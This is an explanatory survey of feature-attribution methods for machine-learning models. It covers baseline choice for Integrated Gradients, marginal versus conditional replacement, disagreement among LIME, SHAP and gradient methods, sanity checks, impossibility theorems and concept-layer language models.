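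The usual baseline for photographs is black, which is why Integrated Gradients scored the black jets as unimportant. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and the formula would give the lesion an importance of zero. A white baseline would instead make white objects seem unimportant. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that any constant baseline makes one particular pixel value unimportant by definition.

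A blurred copy of the photograph has no single fixed colour, but the amount of blur is a compromise. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) recommends enough blur to leave the image without information. With less blur, a large patch of even colour hardly changes, so it scores close to zero on a straight path whether or not the network uses it. More blur brings the copy closer to a single average colour, which reintroduces the problem with constant baselines.

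Averaging also causes problems with tabular data. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained an income classifier whose input columns store categories such as occupation as numeric codes. Training data is commonly summarised by averaging similar rows, but the average of several codes is a fraction, and this model would treat a row with a fractional occupation code as a person with no occupation. Patel therefore used 40 real rows instead of averages.

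Real examples can also serve as baselines for photographs. A method called expected gradients draws many baselines from the training data and averages the Integrated Gradients scores over them, so no colour always scores zero. In the two-input example, averaging over the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 4) gives scores of about (0.95, 1.05). According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), this method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is to be expected, since a plain sky differs from most of the sampled photographs.

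Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, blames the confusion on the lack of a quantitative measure of "missingness". *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that a good baseline would have to suit every input and still resemble the data, and that such a baseline may not exist. Black images and random noise are outliers to most pretrained networks.

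A baseline is easier to defend as one side of a comparison than as the pure absence of a feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats every baseline as making its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing. A rejected loan applicant might reasonably ask for a comparison with accepted applicants, while a developer might prefer a comparison with typical ones. The scores should differ because these are different questions.

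### Replacing a missing feature

Removal methods that draw replacement values from data face a further choice. They can draw them without regard to the features that remain, or only from examples that match those features. The two options give different values of v(S), the output when the model has only the features in S:

marginal: v(S) = the average of f(x_S, x′_rest), with x′ drawn from all the data

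conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X) over the data for which X_S = x_S

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent of each other.

Suppose a lender's model outputs 2 for high earners and 0 for low earners, and ignores the postcode. Half the applicants are high earners in the north, and the other half are low earners in the south. The average output is 1, so the explanation for a northern high earner divides the remaining 1 between income and postcode. Marginal replacement assigns 1 to income and 0 to postcode. Conditional replacement assigns 1/2 to each, because the income can be inferred from the postcode, so knowing either feature raises the expected output to 2.

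Defenders of marginal replacement can point out that the model never uses the postcode, so giving it credit violates the dummy axiom and would mislead an auditor checking whether the lender discriminates by area. With conditional replacement, correlation can also complicate the explanation of a simple model. In an example from *GRANITE* (2026), a feature enters the model only through the term 2·x4. Marginal replacement recovers that term, while conditional replacement adds a nonlinear component that comes from the feature's correlation with another one.

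Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional replacement removes features in a way that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They also prove that it lets every removal method be read as a measure of the information each feature carries. Conditional replacement also keeps the model to realistic inputs, whereas marginal replacement would run the lender's model on southern high earners, who don't exist. Patel cites work showing that an adversary can exploit such unrealistic inputs to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. However, conditional replacement is difficult in practice because it requires estimating how the features vary together, for every subset of them.

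Patel sums up the dispute in a phrase from earlier work, "true to the model or true to the data". Marginal replacement seems better for finding out which features a fixed model uses, provided that the model's outputs on unnatural inputs are meaningful. Conditional replacement is better for finding out what a feature reveals about the output, whether or not the model uses that feature.

### When the replacement looks like evidence

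A network's outputs on unnatural inputs can be misleading. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water usually looks dark. They altered one patch at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the area the network had marked as water.

The maps depended heavily on what they put in the patch:

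- The darkest value in the image data resembles water. Putting it on dry land disturbed the prediction, so land generally scored higher than water.
- The average value of dry land made water the main supporting evidence in some scenes and evidence against the prediction in others.
- Shuffling the pixels within the patch highlighted the shoreline, because it broke up the boundary between water and land.

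Schlegel and Hänsch also replaced patches with random values drawn from the patch's surroundings and with patches copied from other images. On average, the resulting maps looked like those made with the average value of dry land, since most of the data is dry land. Sampling replacements from real data is therefore not neutral either, because they reflect whatever is most common in the data.

Patch size also changed the explanation. A patch of 128 by 128 pixels covers a sixteenth of the image, and replacing it changes the prediction far more than replacing an 8-by-8 patch. But a large patch that contains both a narrow river and its banks gets a single score, so nobody can tell which part was responsible. Patches that followed the outlines in the image reduced this problem.

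### Deletion and insertion scores

Two common scores for comparing maps come from Petsiuk and colleagues' work on RISE. For the deletion score, the software removes the highest-scoring pixels first, runs the network after each step and averages the probability of the predicted class. A low average is good because removing the pixels that matter most should make the probability fall early. For the insertion score, the software starts with an empty image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high average is good.

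These scores also need a replacement value, and the choice can determine which explanations score best. In the two-input example, with (0, 0) as the replacement, removing either input first lowers the output from 2 to 0, so all the explanations in the table get the same deletion score. With (1, 0), removing x1 changes nothing and removing x2 lowers the output to 0, so explanations that rank x2 first score better. With (0, 4), those that rank x1 first score better.

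Schlegel and Hänsch ran into this problem when they first replaced regions with random noise. The network classified the noisy regions as water, regardless of what they had shown. They switched to replacing water with the average value of dry land and dry land with the average value of water. The maps made with the darkest value did poorly on this test, because the network's water map still overlapped well with the true one after most of the supposedly important regions had been replaced. When a map ranked water first, the overlap fell quickly. In one group of scenes, it fell to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 10% of the regions had been replaced. However, the test is not independent of the maps, because some of them were made by covering water with the same average value.

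### Formula or settings

Pihlgren and Främling tested directly whether the attribution formula or the other settings matter more for removal methods. They ran more than 300 pipelines on three image networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. This took nearly a billion model calls. They varied the following settings:

- Segmentation: a 7-by-7 grid, or about 49 segments that follow the colours in the photograph.
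- Sampling: masks that hide one segment, masks that hide all but one, random masks that hide each segment with probability 0.5, or "entropic" masks, which begin with those that hide as few or as many segments as possible.
- Attribution formula: those of LIME, SHAP and RISE, and two older ones. One of these, PDA, scores a segment by how far the average output with it hidden lies below the original output.
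- Scoring: one score for the whole segment, or a score for each pixel that blends the scores of nearby segments.

To rate each map, they hid the photograph's pixels in ten steps, from none to all, and averaged the probability of the predicted class. They did this once with the least influential pixels first and once with the most influential first. The rating, called symmetric relevance gain, is the difference:

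SRG = average with the least influential pixels hidden first − average with the most influential hidden first

The two averages are essentially insertion and deletion scores, and the map's score is the difference between them. If the averages are 45% and 20%, the map scores 25. Earlier work found that each average ranks explanations inconsistently when the replacement changes, while the difference is more reliable.

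The table gives average scores for four of the formulas, in percentage points.

| Masks | LIME | SHAP | PDA | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One segment hidden | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| All but one hidden | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random, 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Random, 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Random, 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Entropic, 400 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
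| Entropic, 4,000 or 8,000 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 |

With thousands of random masks, the formulas differ by at most 1.8 points. Replacing the random masks with entropic ones lowers scores by 5 to 11 points. Random masks were better even for SHAP, whose standard software samples much like the entropic scheme. With 49 segments, so many possible masks hide almost nothing or almost everything that even 8,000 entropic masks all have at most three segments hidden or at most three visible. They probably reveal little about how segments interact when half of the photograph is missing.

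Segmentation also mattered more than the formula. Segments that follow the photograph's colours raised the scores of these four formulas by 2.2 to 2.9 points over a grid, while the formulas differed from one another by at most 1.4 points under the same conditions. Scoring each pixel separately added 1.4 to 2.1 points with a grid but only 0.5 to 0.8 with colour-based segments. The evidence for scoring pixels separately is therefore weaker than the evidence for segmentation and sampling, at least when the segments follow the image's colours.

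The clear exception is the row with 50 random masks, which are too few for a regression. In that row, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8 and RISE scored 16.0. The formula therefore matters a lot when a user can make only a few model calls.

The exact figures warrant caution for two reasons. The test could favour explanations based on removal, because it also removes pixels and replaces them with the photograph's average colour, which is similar to the average ImageNet colour the methods use. The SHAP column may also differ from what standard KernelSHAP would give, because Pihlgren and Främling multiply both sides of the regression by each mask's weight, which squares the weight in a least-squares fit. They add that nobody knows whether a high score makes a map more useful to people.

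### The disagreement problem

Pihlgren and Främling compared only removal methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME and KernelSHAP with four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used eight predictive models and four datasets of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

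Researchers first asked 25 data scientists what counts as disagreement between explanations. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, so differences in size did not concern them. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One described two explanations of the same loan denial, where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

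Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. If one explanation ranks income first, debt second and age third, and another ranks debt first, income second and savings third, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

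For a neural network trained on the data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite order for some people, with correlations below zero. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where the features are words, and rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

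Most of this can't be due to too few samples. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more than earlier work recommended. On the defendant data, which has seven features, KernelSHAP used all 128 possible masks, which gives exact Shapley values.

They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of the participants' reasons concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness.

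Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements between explanations at work (86%) relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or offered no way to resolve them. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

### Reruns and software defaults

Explanations can disagree even when they come from the same method. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times, keeping the trained model fixed but drawing a new set of 100 background rows each time. SHAP's official tutorials commonly use a background of that size. In one credit example, two of the runs had none of their top three features in common.

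The explanations varied more between runs on some datasets than on others. For a transformer trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature kept its place in about 96% of runs. The credit dataset has ten features, so the limit of 1,024 masks allowed every combination, and the variation there probably came from the background rows. Explanations of confident predictions were not always more stable. When several features have similar scores, a small change is enough to reorder them.

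Averages of clusters of similar rows hardly change between runs, and Hwang and colleagues found that using them instead of random rows made the explanations much more stable. But these explanations often differed from those obtained with the full training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows.

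A library's default settings can change what an explanation describes without the user noticing. Patel switched off two such defaults. The SHAP library selects features before fitting its regression, which can set some scores to exactly zero and break completeness. The LIME library sorts every numerical column into four bins and explains membership of a bin, so an explanation might concern an age range instead of an exact age. Switching LIME's binning back on improved the surrogate's typical fit from about 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although its features were then bins instead of exact values.

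The first stage of the pipeline, choosing which output to explain, can change the explanation. In the logistic regression analysis in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), SHAP explains the raw score and LIME explains the probability, so their explanations differ partly because they explain different outputs.

Patel's own experiment tested how data preparation affects the explanation. The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, trained on exact ages. Patel rounded the ages to a few values before they reached the model, then compared the change in the score for age with the change between simple reruns. With three equally wide bins, every age below about 41 became 29. The median KernelSHAP score for age moved 59 times as much as it did between reruns, although only 5.8% of the predicted classes changed. LIME scores varied more between reruns, and in four of the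 six binning schemes rounding had no larger effect than that variation.

The top three features usually stayed the same throughout, so someone reading the explanation as a shortlist would have noticed no change. But the scores moved enough to change the answer for someone using them to judge how much age mattered. Patel recommends an easy check before attributing a change in an explanation to some setting: rerunning the method with nothing changed to see how far the scores move.

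The choice of model is another source of disagreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with the same predictive behaviour across 24 datasets. Models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, had similar attributions, while models of different types often had very different ones. These differing explanations may both be correct, because two models can reach the same predictions from different features, and a faithful explanation should reveal that.

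### Different answers to different questions

Many researchers don't consider disagreement between methods a serious problem, because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, since the answer depends on which axioms the user prefers. They recommend reporting attribution scores together with the assumptions behind them, including the baseline, the path and the way of removing features.

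The results of Krishna and colleagues support this reply. On the tabular data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures sensitivity and ranks x1 higher in the two-input example, while the second measures contribution and ranks x2 higher. Agreement within the second pair also has a mathematical reason. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input whenever scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, as it does in a ReLU network without biases. The constant −5 breaks this property in the two-input example, where the two methods give different scores but rank the inputs in the same order.

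The reply works well for the choice between views of importance, and for baselines and replacement values that a user has chosen for a reason. It doesn't apply to two runs of the same method that give different top features, or to a regression fitted to too few masks, because in those cases the question is the same and at least one answer is a poor estimate. It also helps only users who know which question they are asking, and the participants who picked an explanation because it was newer or felt right weren't choosing by which question it answered.

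Another response is to train models on which the methods agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, agreement improved while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

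The likely reason is that this training pushes the network towards a linear function, so its slopes vary little from one input to another. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a bank that can choose which model to deploy, but it doesn't help anyone explain a network already in use. Two methods can also agree on a ranking and both be wrong about what the network uses, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement alone doesn't make a model more interpretable.

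## Whether an attribution tells you what the model does

Checking an attribution against a network is hard because nobody knows beforehand what the network uses. Some researchers damage the network and check that the attribution changes, while others design tasks for which they know what the network uses. Researchers have also proved theorems about what any attribution could reveal, and these results are more discouraging than the experimental ones.

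### Scrambling the weights

A trained network and a copy with random weights compute different things, so their explanations should differ. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new saliency map with the original at each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

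In their other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures. If a method produces the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't be explaining anything the properly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

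The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces the fine-grained maps that Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied by Grad-CAM's, failed the weight test. Its maps and the combined maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they still looked sharp and sensible. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a network.

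The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. With the signs kept, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, so much of the outline comes from the photograph. For example, if three pixels have values 0, 0 and 1, the first two score 0 whatever their slopes are, and the third scores its own slope. The third pixel therefore ranks first in absolute value for practically any network, although the network still determines the sign of its score.

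Whether Integrated Gradients passes the randomization test therefore depends partly on post-processing. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites later work in which the method passed when the signs of its attributions were kept, and argues that methods can fail the test for reasons other than ignoring the model's weights.

Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two things, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, since its maps highlighted whichever object determined the answer and looked different from those of a random network. The plain gradient passed too, so the modified test gave no reason to prefer either method. The result probably changed because, in a photograph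 of a single bird, any map that follows the outlines will highlight the bird, whether or not the network has learned anything.

Failing the 2018 test is thus weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing it isn't strong evidence for a method either. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would explain nothing about the network, but it would pass both tests because it would produce a completely new map after every change to the network.

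### Controls against false discoveries

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain activity that apparently predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs similar controls. It demonstrates this with the language model BERT, using entirely random weights. An uncorrected analysis of the model's internal values on 300 sentences from film reviews still found apparent links to whether a review was positive.

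The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and compare it with what the same method finds in randomised networks. Suppose a researcher repeats the analysis on 20 networks with random weights and gets a weaker result every time. If the trained network were no different from the others, the chance of this would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The comparison requires no retraining. Randomising only one block of layers shows whether the result depends on what that block learned.

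*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that beating a random network is a low bar, but considers it a more serious problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. In the two-input example, max(0, 3·x1 + x2 − 5) at (1, 4), completeness alone allows the scores (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and more data will not decide among them. Researchers should therefore state which questions about the model an explanation has to answer, which forms of explanation they allow and how they measure error. Once they fix those choices, it is a factual question whether one explanation fits best or several fit equally well.

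This is good advice for anyone who publishes a claim about a network. The paper exempts exploratory work, where an explanation only has to suggest something worth testing.

### Tests with a known answer

A more demanding check is to test attributions on images made so that only a known region can indicate the class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) puts circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background is unrelated to the class, so any score there counts as an error, and some of the shapes are small enough to be difficult for methods that produce coarse maps. The correct map is still partly an assumption, because a network could tell triangles from squares by a single corner, and a faithful map would then leave out the rest of the shape. It is also unclear how well results on pasted shapes carry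 over to, for example, medical scans.

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, designed the prediction tasks and left the images unaltered. They used about 45,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. One of their examples shows why they wanted such a test. They trained a network to estimate age from a scan and explained its predictions for patients with multiple sclerosis and for healthy people. According to LRP, the brain's fluid-filled ventricles mattered more in the patients, but according to SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT, they mattered less. The disagreement can't simply be due to some methods measuring sensitivity and others contribution, because DeepLIFT and LRP both measure contribution.

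The basic task was to predict a property of one brain structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. Head size, age and the scanner make measurements from all over the brain vary together, so a network could estimate the raw volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, and a map that highlights the ventricles might then be right. Siegel and colleagues therefore collected measurements of other structures, extracted the main patterns of variation that these share, and subtracted from the target everything that the patterns could predict. To check that the remaining signal came from the target structure, they blanked out that structure in the scans, which made the network's predictions almost worthless.

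Three further tasks were closer to medical practice:

- Two artificial diseases, each defined by a high value for one structure and a low value for another, tested whether a map could show two separate regions at once.
- Predicting the total amount of damage in the brain's white matter tested patterns that differ from person to person, with a separate outline of the damage for each scan.
- Predicting age has no known answer, so the researchers could only compare the maps with 17 signs of ageing from earlier studies.

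For each task, they trained a three-dimensional version of ResNet-50. Where they knew the correct region, they measured what share of a map's total score fell inside it. They also counted how often this region was among the three highest-scoring, and how often unrelated regions scored high.

Grad-CAM did badly even on the simple tasks. Its maps were diffuse, and their top three regions often didn't include the correct one. LRP with its usual mixtures of rules produced sharper maps but marked large areas unrelated to the task, often on both sides of the brain. A doctor could easily mistake this pattern for a real, widespread effect. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate and rarely marked unrelated regions.

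LRP's problem seems to come from its mixtures of rules rather than from passing relevance back through the layers, because gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP's basic rule, did well. Siegel and colleagues suspect that the other rules pull relevance towards high-contrast borders, such as the edges of the ventricles. Those rules also play down evidence that lowers the output. That may help to outline an object in a photograph, but it is a mistake when the output is a quantity such as volume, because signs of a small volume matter as much as signs of a large one. They have not yet tested which cause is responsible.

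The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs. With the same software and a two-dimensional ResNet, LRP and Grad-CAM scored high on ImageNet and SmoothGrad scored lower. Siegel and colleagues conclude that LRP and Grad-CAM suit natural images but transfer poorly to brain scans. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ, since most of the brain tasks predict a quantity and ImageNet networks choose a class. The test on photographs also assumes that the network relies on the object rather than the background. The brain-scan result deserves more weight because the researchers checked where the signal was.

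Their check doesn't rule out that some of the relevance outside the target structure could be correct. The network predicts what remains after subtracting variation shared across the brain, so it might use other structures to work out how much to subtract. Blanking out the target structure would still ruin the predictions, because the other structures predict nothing on their own. SmoothGrad's maps are evidence against this being the main explanation for the outside relevance, since a network that relied heavily on other structures should also have large slopes there.

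The brain-scan tests measure only location, so they support using SmoothGrad to find where a network of this type gets its information, but not how much each structure added to a prediction. Siegel and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second architecture but did not test transformers. Grad-CAM's result is also a reason to be cautious about the randomisation tests, because Grad-CAM had passed them.

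### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

Experiments cover only the networks tested. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a feature's score can reveal about networks in general in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who sees the score and wants to know how the output responds when that feature changes within some range. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

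The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, measured so that the applicant has an income of 1 and the baseline is 0. By completeness, the score for income must equal f(1) − f(0). Here are three possible models, each made of straight pieces:

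| Model | Change from 0 to 0.5 | Change from 0.5 to 1 | Score for income | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | Raises the output |
| B | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Lowers the output |
| C | −4.5 | +0.5 | −4 | Raises the output |

The last straight piece of each model extends slightly past an income of 1. A and B have the same score, but a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. A and C behave identically for incomes near 1, yet A's score is 1 and C's is −4.

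The theorem generalises this. Suppose the user has any rule for turning a score into a verdict, such as "a positive score means that more income helps". Let the sensitivity be the probability of a correct verdict in the worst case among the models where more income doesn't help, and the specificity the same probability among the models where it does. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case no rule beats guessing. The proof works like the table. For any two behaviours near the input, one can change the model farther from the input so that both versions get the same score. A rule based on that score must then give the same verdict for both.

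The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question, because the function has to bend outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave as desired near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can easily represent such functions. Linear models don't meet the second assumption, and the usual methods give correct answers for them.

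This is not an objection to SHAP as a way of dividing up an output. Ancona and colleagues' investment example showed that you can't tell from a contribution what the next dollar would return. In the two-input example with a baseline of (1, 0), x1 scores 0 although the output responds to it three times as strongly as to x2. But people do read the scores as measures of how strongly the output responds to each input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measure of survival.

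A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked how well the attribution scores could predict the direction of that change and predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

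### When an explanation rules something out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) set a more modest standard. They ask whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's other predictions that the user couldn't already infer from the prediction being explained. Their results are for tabular data.

The answer depends on what the user knows beforehand, which they represent as a class of functions that the model might be. For an input x0, they define two subsets of this class:

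F_predict = the functions that give the same output as the model at x0

F_explain = the functions in F_predict that also get the same explanation at x0

The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that a function in F_predict produces a set of outputs that no function in F_explain can match. Otherwise the explanation rules out nothing about how the model treats other inputs. For example, an explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but not informative.

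If the user knows that the model is linear, a gradient is as informative as possible, because the output and the gradient together determine the whole function. But suppose the model may also have tiny ripples, as in

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000·(x − x0))

This function stays within 0.01 of the straight line x, but its slope at x0 is 11. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives a slope of −9. Two models with almost identical predictions can therefore have gradients with opposite signs.

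The general proof uses the same idea. One can alter any differentiable function in a tiny region around x0 to give it any gradient at x0, without changing its value at any point in a given finite sample. Gradients are therefore uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and even for those whose slopes stay below a fixed limit. They become informative if the rate at which the slope changes is also limited, because the slope at x0 then restricts the function's outputs throughout a region around x0.

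SHAP uses more of the function, but it is still uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. With marginal replacement, the scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x0. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost certainly contains no such points. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate every sample point in its own tiny box, give it any output, and still produce any given set of SHAP values. A tree with at most K levels can produce at most 2^K different outputs. A large enough sample can use all of them, and the tree then cannot match every possible set of SHAP values, so SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth.

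Explaining several inputs doesn't help, because the same arguments apply to any finite number of explanations. The assumption that features are continuous matters more, because many columns in real tables hold categories or whole numbers, such as age in years, and applicants often share a value. The result for deep trees doesn't cover such data.

The definition also covers only what an explanation rules out with certainty. A user who believes that trained models rarely contain sharp ripples may reasonably learn something from a gradient, even though the gradient doesn't rule out rippled functions. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability to future work. Their theorems are most relevant when someone needs a guarantee, such as when a patient's treatment depends on an explanation.

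### Why the two papers differ on gradients

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably show whether a feature matters for sufficiently small changes, and that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't. Günther and colleagues find gradients uninformative for the same kind of rich function class. The two results are compatible because the first holds only when the changes are small enough.

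The gradient of a differentiable function describes the effect of a small enough change in the input, but how small depends on the function. For the rippled function above, it is around a thousandth of a unit, and other functions have finer ripples. Someone who knows only that the model is differentiable can't name any distance over which the gradient holds, so they can't use it to infer anything about the model's behavior at other inputs.

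Bilodeau and colleagues state their result with a single distance for a whole class of models, so it can't hold for all differentiable functions. For any distance, a constant function and a steep enough parabola can both have a slope of zero at the input, but only the parabola changes noticeably within that distance. The result holds only for classes of models whose slopes can't change too fast, and Günther and colleagues also find gradients informative for such models.

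Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores depend on what the model does near a distant baseline, even when the user is asking about a very small change to the input. Gradients are therefore the better choice for such questions if the user has some reason to think the model is smooth.

### Correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different kind of limit. When features carry nearly the same information, no method can rank every feature, be faithful to each model and give the same ranking after retraining. Suppose two such features are income and debt-to-income ratio. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another run, with a different random seed, may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to change between these runs, so one that stays the same is wrong about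 one of the models unless it declares a tie.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. They propose averaging SHAP scores over about 25 separately trained models and reporting ties where the order keeps changing. This suits a researcher who wants to learn about the data, but not a rejected applicant, because the lender used one particular model, and that model may really have relied on income.

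### Models built to be explained

Some researchers conclude from such results that people should stop explaining opaque models after the fact. The best-known call to stop, which Günther and colleagues cite, came from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in 2019. She wrote that post hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong" and recommended using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead.

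Her proposal is easiest to apply to tables with a few meaningful columns, where a short list of rules or a small tree may predict well enough. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, whose last author, Julius Adebayo, led the work on randomisation tests, tries to extend it to text. The paper sets two requirements that ordinary training doesn't guarantee: an attribution must correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and training must have prepared the model for that intervention.

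The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of labelled concepts between the main network and the output. The raw score of each possible word is the sum of the concepts' contributions and an unexplained remainder. If a cooking concept contributes 1.2 to the raw score of "olive", removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 1.2, so the explanation of this step must be faithful.

The concept layer made models slightly worse, which is the usual objection to such constraints, but the effect didn't grow with scale in training runs that covered a thousandfold range of computation. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This shows that a model of this size can be useful with a concept layer, though the comparison can't separate the layer's contribution to the gap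 from that of the shorter training.

The guarantee also covers only the step from concepts to words, not how the main network arrived at the concepts, so it is narrower than a reader might expect from the word "interpretable". The labels can be incomplete too. A concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, in which case its numerical contribution would still be exact, but a reader would misunderstand what it came from.

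### What defenders of post hoc explanation can answer

Defenders can reply that the worst case is not typical, because the theorems consider every function a network could represent and training produces only some of them. The experiments support this reply for some methods and purposes. SmoothGrad located the right brain structures, and simple gradient methods predicted the effect of moderate changes on some tabular datasets. The experiments don't support it for using SHAP and Integrated Gradients to predict the effect of such changes, since both methods were close to guessing even on ordinary trained networks.

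Another reply is that many uses don't need a guarantee. Günther and colleagues agree that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong suggestion does little harm. When LIME highlighted the header word "Posting" in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, a developer could check this suggestion by counting how often the word occurred in each group of training messages.

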